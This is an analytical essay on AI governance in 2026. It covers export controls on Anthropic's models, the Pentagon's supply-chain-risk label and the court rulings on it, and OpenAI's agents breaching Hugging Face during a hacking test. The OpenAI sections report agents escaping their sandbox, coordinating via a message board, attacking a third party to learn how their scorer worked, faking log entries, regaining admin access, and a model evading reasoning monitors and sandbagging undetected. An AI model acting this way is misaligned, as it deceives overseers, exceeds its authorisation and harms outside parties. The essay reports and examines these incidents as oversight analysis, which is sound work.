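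Export law clearly covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, if a company sends them abroad. Users of Fable 5 never received the weights. They typed requests and got back answers from Anthropic's computers.

To reach those users, Commerce had to treat the model as "technology" and access to it as an export. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the item. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that BIS has traditionally taken "release" to mean handing over something like source code, and that calling a chatbot's answer a release is "a considerable stretch".

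BIS had taken the narrower view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which it would have had little need to do if BIS already had that power. The provision on military intelligence fits even less well. It applies to a short list of countries, yet Lutnick used it against Canadians and Britons, including some who worked at Anthropic.

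The government has a better argument than these objections suggest. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Both arguments would support blocking certain answers or users, but neither easily justifies a ban on every foreign national in the world.

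### An export control that worked as a recall

Lutnick's letter restricted who could receive the two models, as an export license does, rather than taking them off the market for repair, as a recall would. It did not forbid Americans to use either model, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check nationality. In strictly legal terms, the worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying.

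According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or "de-deploy the model", and imposed the export control when it refused. He hoped Anthropic would fix it and that "Fable goes back into general release". Those are the terms of a product recall, and they don't mention keeping the model from particular countries. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Only four weeks earlier, Trump's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

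Congress wrote a law about sending sensitive technology abroad, and an agency used it to withdraw a product at home. This is mandate drift, as when "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call. Another such letter may not have the same effect, because a company that verifies its users' nationality could obey it and keep its American customers. The threat still has some force. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that skipped the voluntary process, and that companies now understood this. On June 26 OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

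The government may well need a power to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, and Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. If officials really believed that Fable 5 was giving strangers a working cyber weapon, an 18-day interruption was a reasonable precaution, even on doubtful evidence. But a recall law would normally require the agency to show the maker its evidence, hear a reply and say what fix would be enough. By using export law, Commerce avoided these requirements and did not have to explain why models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

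## The Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic

The Commerce Department lifted its June export order before any court could rule on it, but two courts did rule on an earlier action against Anthropic. In February and March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a legal term Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. On August 27 a federal judge in California called the label baseless, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for it. The two courts considered largely the same events under different laws.

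### The contract quarrel

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

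In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal weapons and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in three months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

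The Pentagon thought the law, not a vendor, should set the limits. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being dangerous. An official who accepts it can stop buying Claude, which both sides agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

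### Four orders in five days

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, and the orders began the next day.

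| Date | Order | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump's social media post | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out |
| February 27 | Hegseth's social media post | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by any company that does business with the military |
| March 3 | Label under Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Supplying Anthropic products for the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through a contractor |
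| March 3 | Label under a 2018 supply chain security act | Use of Anthropic products in Pentagon systems, or by contractors in their Pentagon work |

Hegseth's post went furthest because, read literally, it barred a cloud company that sold services to the Army from also selling computing power to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law authorized this. Anthropic estimated that the orders could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

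Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the threat assessment, a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the two posts. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before the department uses Section 3252, but Lin found that Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the label. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, says officials produced nearly all the supporting record within two days.

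### How Lin tested the fear of sabotage

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation. In his view the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors. Lin compared this with what Anthropic's executives had sworn about how the Pentagon uses Claude:

- Anthropic delivers the model and then cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down.
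- The model does not change by itself, so an update means replacing it with a new one.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it.
- Anthropic cannot see what military users type.

These witnesses worked for Anthropic, so their word alone would prove little. But the Pentagon, which could inspect its own systems and had started an audit for intrusions, offered no evidence against them. Its lawyers stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides whether to install a future model, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

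The Pentagon's remaining argument concerned trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The government did not cite anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

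Lin then asked whether officials had behaved as if they believed the claim. A few days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. It makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to build software for the military, though a government might reasonably want to compel delivery of an essential product from a maker it considered merely difficult. On March 4, the day after the formal labels, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. By April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos Preview. Outsiders can often compare officials' claims with their conduct even when they cannot see the intelligence.

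Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that officials had punished it for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before blacklisting it. She held that an openly stated contract position is not the covert sabotage that Section 3252 covers. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Lin rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

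Her order also struck down decisions by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The order did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

### Why the appeals court upheld the label

Anthropic challenged the label under the 2018 act separately, in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. A three-judge panel refused to suspend it while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They issued the order on April 8, a day after the ceasefire with Iran took hold.

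Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes the definition that decided the case. Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Katsas's argument ran roughly as follows:

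1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
2. Training a model to refuse tasks changes how it works, so it counts as manipulating the product.
3. The act is concerned with what a supplier does and not with its reasons, so the Pentagon did not have to show a bad motive.
4. Claude had refused tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.
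5. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would make Claude refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted.

Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The evidence for the fourth step was modest. The refusals Lin examined occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic had also resolved the refusals the appeals court cited, and that the government had abandoned its claim about interference with deployed models in that case too. The appeals judges thought it was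 enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could, in theory, send updates.

The second step matters most for other companies. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading every one of them manipulates its product. Only the Pentagon's opinion of which refusals matter would then distinguish a supply chain risk from an ordinary supplier. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words describe different threats.

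Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed with her colleagues about the act's definition of a supply chain risk. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She and both judges in the majority are Republican appointees.

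### The same events under two laws

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or any other manipulation |
| Question for the court | Did officials have a concrete reason to expect covert sabotage? | Could officials reasonably fear that Claude would refuse military work? |
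| Evidence that settled it | Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and officials had no sign of a plan to sabotage one | Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude, and past refusals |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | To obtain a contract term they thought essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the orders took effect | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the label |

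Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's result, because the statute she applied requires an adversary and the one he applied does not. That difference explains why the courts disagreed about the label, but it does not fully explain why they disagreed about the officials' motive or about notice. Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were much broader and more insulting than the formal labels, while the appeals court judged only a narrower ban.

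The direct evidence on motive favors Lin's reading, because Michael's memo cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the risk level. The appeals court's reading is still plausible, because the Pentagon had demanded the contract change months before Anthropic discussed the dispute publicly. But a contract dispute better explains why the Pentagon would drop Anthropic than why Hegseth would try to stop every military contractor from doing business with it.

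Neither court found that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. Lin examined the claim and found no support for it. The appeals court upheld the label because of restrictions that Anthropic openly describes. A contractor who hears only that judges upheld a finding of "supply chain risk" could easily assume something worse.

The ban under the 2018 act remains in force for the Pentagon and its contractors, while other agencies may use Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order from March was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

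### How much judges defer

Judicial deference can settle a case before anyone tests the evidence, as in Judge Pauley's ruling on the phone records program. Under milder forms of deference, a judge asks whether officials could reasonably have reached their conclusion, without deciding whether it was right. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao asked at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their answer, that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. Lin said she also owed the government deference, but found that even maximum deference could not make up for the lack of a reason to expect sabotage.

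In its January 2025 TikTok decision, the US Supreme Court deferred to a government threat assessment that had more evidence behind it. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. The justices upheld the law without a dissent. They accepted the government's prediction that China could use TikTok to collect data on the app's 170 million American users, although the government had not shown that China had done so. ByteDance controlled the software, and Chinese law can oblige companies to help with state intelligence work, so China had a known way to get the data.

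Congress had also debated the TikTok law and passed it with support from both parties. Hegseth announced the Anthropic label by himself before anyone had written the assessment, which described a mechanism that did not exist. Judges who defer to predictions can still ask whether the danger is physically possible and whether officials examined it before acting. The appeals court could skip these questions about sabotage only because it read the 2018 act as covering ordinary refusals.

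### Evidence that one side cannot see

In the TikTok case, the government also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The justices decided the case on the public record alone. When American judges do rely on such evidence, they usually read it with nobody there to point out its weaknesses.

Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person's interests in closed hearings that the person and their own lawyers cannot attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases and extended it to civil lawsuits in 2013. A special advocate can read the secret material, cross-examine government witnesses and argue that more of the material should be made public. But after reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission, so they cannot ask whether an accusation has an innocent explanation.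 Special advocates have also complained that in practice they cannot call their own expert witnesses.

Such an advocate would have been useful in 2006, when the surveillance court accepted the government's theory of phone records after hearing only one side. The Anthropic case didn't need one, because the government filed its whole record on Lin's public docket. Anthropic could read Michael's memo, and it refuted his main claim with technical evidence. If officials had classified the memo, a special advocate without an AI expert might not have known that a deployed model cannot change by itself. Checking classified claims about AI would probably depend more on cleared engineers than on cleared lawyers.

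Companies already have some protection when the evidence against them is not secret. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Before officials label a company a security risk, they must give it the unclassified material they plan to rely on and let it reply in writing, unless they can show a particular need for urgency. Lin applied that rule to Anthropic. A reply would have taken Anthropic a few days and could have corrected the Pentagon's main mistake before the label took effect.

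### The race argument for military AI

Hegseth had a wider reason for refusing vendors' limits. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, he described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfect models. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon AI contract. If an enemy adopts AI for planning and targeting first, the delay could endanger American troops. Commanders also cannot stop in the middle of an operation to call a company for an exception. Michael said Anthropic had suggested such calls in December 2025.

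The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Claude. In May 2026 it agreed with other AI companies to use their models on its classified networks. Michael said in June that about two-thirds of the transition was complete and that models from OpenAI and Google were arriving with minimal disruption. Contractors had until September 29 to remove Anthropic's software.

The AI Now Institute, whose chief AI scientist had questioned Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, argues that claims of an AI arms race are unsubstantiated. In its view, officials and companies use the supposed race to justify looser safety standards than engineers apply to other military systems. It points out that the United States developed strict limits on acceptable risk for nuclear systems during the Cold War, when it was plainly in an arms race.

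The institute's argument does not show that China is slow to adopt military AI, and Chinese companies make strong models. To judge the Pentagon's claim, outsiders would need to know how China's military uses those models, and whether fielding a model a few months earlier gives enough advantage to outweigh the extra errors. Most of that information is secret or does not exist yet. The claim is therefore as hard for outsiders to check as Michael's memo, but no company can sue to test it.

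The ban is hard to reconcile with the case for speed. If Claude was as good as Hegseth said, removing it during a race slowed the military down because of a dispute over two uses that Anthropic considered beyond the model's abilities or outside the protection of existing law. If the replacements worked as smoothly as Michael said, the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without calling Anthropic a threat. The 30-day target would also leave officials less time to test each model before use. Lin relied on those Pentagon checks, which made the fear of sabotage hard to defend.

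## OpenAI's pauses and releases after the Hugging Face breach

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might one day sabotage military systems but had no sign that it was planning to, whereas OpenAI's models did attack another company. In July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI paused training, restarted it, released the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking, paused again and shelved that model's successor. OpenAI held most of the evidence for each of these decisions.

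### The breach and the warnings before it

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it on agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. It switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. It intended to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from each other, but both barriers failed. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, took four private code repositories and read some internal data.

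Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 20, while investigating an alert about its internal systems, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had also found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

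OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not have to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut the service down. It resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and within a day the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the messages meant. The July 7 restart was the first of the summer's decisions, and nobody outside the company knew that OpenAI was making it.

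### Two reports from one set of records

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The joint report is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

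| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood |
| Time | More than five weeks | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Period covered | May to late July | June 26 to July 13, nearly all of it from July 7 |
| Records | Its own systems, plus details from Hugging Face | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board |
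| Who chose the records | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly in response to the reviewers' requests |
| Who could cut the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public |

OpenAI at first planned a single two-day visit for the reviewers and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways, and in their drafts the reviewers noted the gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

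The reviewers then tested whether this set was complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from the result that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This kind of test guards well against selective presentation, and few of the outside checks on Iraq or on Mythos Preview included anything like it. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not detect anything missing from both.

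Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Those on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the others.

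The two reports agree that an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model, accounted for about 5% of the agents. The reports also agree on the rough dates and on the agents' cooperation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because the reviewers worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. Hugging Face's investigation is better confirmation because the company had its own records of the attack.

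### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI said that agents trying to solve their test tasks inferred that Hugging Face might host useful material, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the task requires, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face hoping that records of other test runs there would show how the scorer decided. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

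The difference between the two accounts affects what OpenAI needs to fix. An agent that studies how to deceive the scorer, instead of just stealing the test answers, might learn to deceive other kinds of oversight. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the reviewers saw were interested in tampering with their own records, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, all in small trials. In every explanation the reviewers found, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

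### What the reviewers could not check

OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out:

- how the behavior arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how far the intruders had got into anyone's systems;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs were adequate.

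The reviewers also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

The cutoff date excluded an incident that matters for what OpenAI did next. On July 19, six days after the review period ended, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI disclosed in its report that this model came from the same family as Astra, its next major release, but had different final training. OpenAI has since written that Astra "was not involved in the Hugging Face incident". That appears to be correct, but the related model broke into OpenAI's own systems within the same two weeks, and no outside reviewer has published an examination of its transcripts.

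The reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they analyzed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for this. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admitted that some of their editing decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

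Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the review was worth. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI could cut the text and refuse access next time. Another replied to similar complaints that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return when they needed more material. Both are right, but the first point matters more for what followed. The review is good evidence of what the agents did over six days in July, but it is no evidence that OpenAI's repairs worked, which the company had to judge before restarting.

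### The two-week pause and the August 28 restart

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced the company's first pause after it had ended. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models meant for release. It did not give the dates, so outsiders did not know when to look for signs of the pause, such as a drop in computing use. The largest planned training run was still on hold.

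There is no good reason to think that OpenAI made up the pause, which it described as costly. Its new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An outside inspector could check whether staff follow these specific rules, but on August 18 OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed.

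The largest run restarted on August 28. OpenAI disclosed this four days later and said its new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not name any outside body that had confirmed this and had not said in advance what test result would be good enough for a restart.

Outside checks are more valuable for a restart than for a pause. An unnecessary pause mostly wastes OpenAI's own time, but restarting too early may harm others, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Yet the public had a 91-page outside report on the breach and nothing comparable on the repairs.

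### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

While training was on hold, OpenAI was also assessing how dangerous Astra was. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. It had used the same precautionary reasoning for biology in 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the news first to a reporter and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules.

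On September 1 OpenAI replaced the doubt with a definite rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI published three kinds of evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a private version from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

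Outsiders could not repeat the private test or the expert trials. They may eventually be able to confirm the two previously unknown flaws, because OpenAI was reporting them to the software's developers, and a fix would be public proof that a flaw existed. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on its own tasks, which use current commercial software with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy tasks rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%. These results are good outside evidence of a large improvement, but they do not settle whether Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI decides which targets count as well protected.

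The rating was probably honest. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the higher rating made its work slower and more expensive. A company that only wanted publicity could have stopped at "cannot rule out", which had already made news.

### Releasing Astra

On September 3, two days after the rating, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. To protect the public, it restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, so most independent security researchers can test only a version that refuses the requests they would most want to try.

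Outsiders now most needed to check OpenAI's claims about safety. The company had to show that criminals could not easily misuse Astra and that Astra would not attack anyone by itself. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol.

On the second, OpenAI had built traps modeled on the July breach. It gave agents ExploitGym's hardest tasks, along with a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The launch announcement gave Sol's figure as 48%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI may have changed the test or counted differently.

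Finding no failures in testing is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row. At a 3% failure rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 300 failures, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, so the public had no time to examine it beforehand. Six days later, the company revised the section on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In *GPT-6 Astra*, a critic on LessWrong went further and dismissed general claims about alignment that rest on scores from ordinary tasks.

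In the same document, OpenAI admits a more worrying problem with its second line of defense, which is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra controls that text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring is less reliable at catching such behavior in Astra than it was in Sol, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI told them.

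### What the UK institute found after the release

On September 28, 25 days after the release began, AISI, the British government's testing body, published a post on how Astra behaves in simulated attacks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

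OpenAI's trap test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right, because the tests measured different behaviors. OpenAI checked whether a model that was failing a test would attack the systems around it, as its agents had done in July. AISI checked whether a model given a hacking task would attack outsiders along the way. Astra seems to have improved greatly on the first problem and become worse on the second, related one. Anyone who had read only OpenAI's trap results would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's simulation too.

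AISI tested Astra with safeguards off, and the July breach also happened with safeguards off, inside OpenAI's own testing program. AISI's tests are therefore a reasonable guide to how Astra might behave in that program. They are a poorer guide to how it behaves for paying customers, who get a version with classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI could also fairly point out that AISI's targets were simulated.

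Part of the finding was already public before September 28. According to Socket, which sells software security tools, the system card published on release day described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and invented false identities, but the launch announcement left this out. A customer who read only the announcement would have read that Astra stayed within its limits.

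Outside testers face the same hazard as OpenAI. AISI has reported unsanctioned behavior by agents during a routine hacking test. On October 1, it described recent changes to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The restart lasted less than a month. By September 25, OpenAI had announced that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to get answers, so this pause was much broader than the one in August.

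Press accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around limits on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. AP linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

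The September 20 incident is the closest thing to a public test of OpenAI's August 28 decision to restart its largest run. OpenAI restarted it because new controls were in place, some of which were supposed to keep training agents off the internet. Twenty-three days later, an agent reached it anyway. It is unclear whether this happened in the same run. In OpenAI's favor, it stopped the affected run and disclosed the problem within days, whereas in June its staff had let a suspicious test continue.

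As in July, people outside OpenAI may hold some of the evidence. Whoever operates the chatbot or the government websites could compare their own records with OpenAI's account. But they cannot check whether the condition for resuming has been met, because only OpenAI can say when it is confident.

OpenAI kept extending its public products despite the pause. On September 29 it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

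On September 28, the day AISI published its results, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorized to do. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests because the model is unreleased. But they have less reason to challenge this decision than the release of Astra, because it was cautious and meant giving up a planned release.

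Outsiders have reason to ask what standard OpenAI applied. Astra had also gone outside its authorized scope, in more than a quarter of AISI's runs, and it stayed on sale. GPT-6.1 may have behaved much worse than Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the September incident. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same test to tell which.

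## Audits and evaluators placed inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but kept selling Astra, and only OpenAI had the test results that could explain why. Earlier that month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

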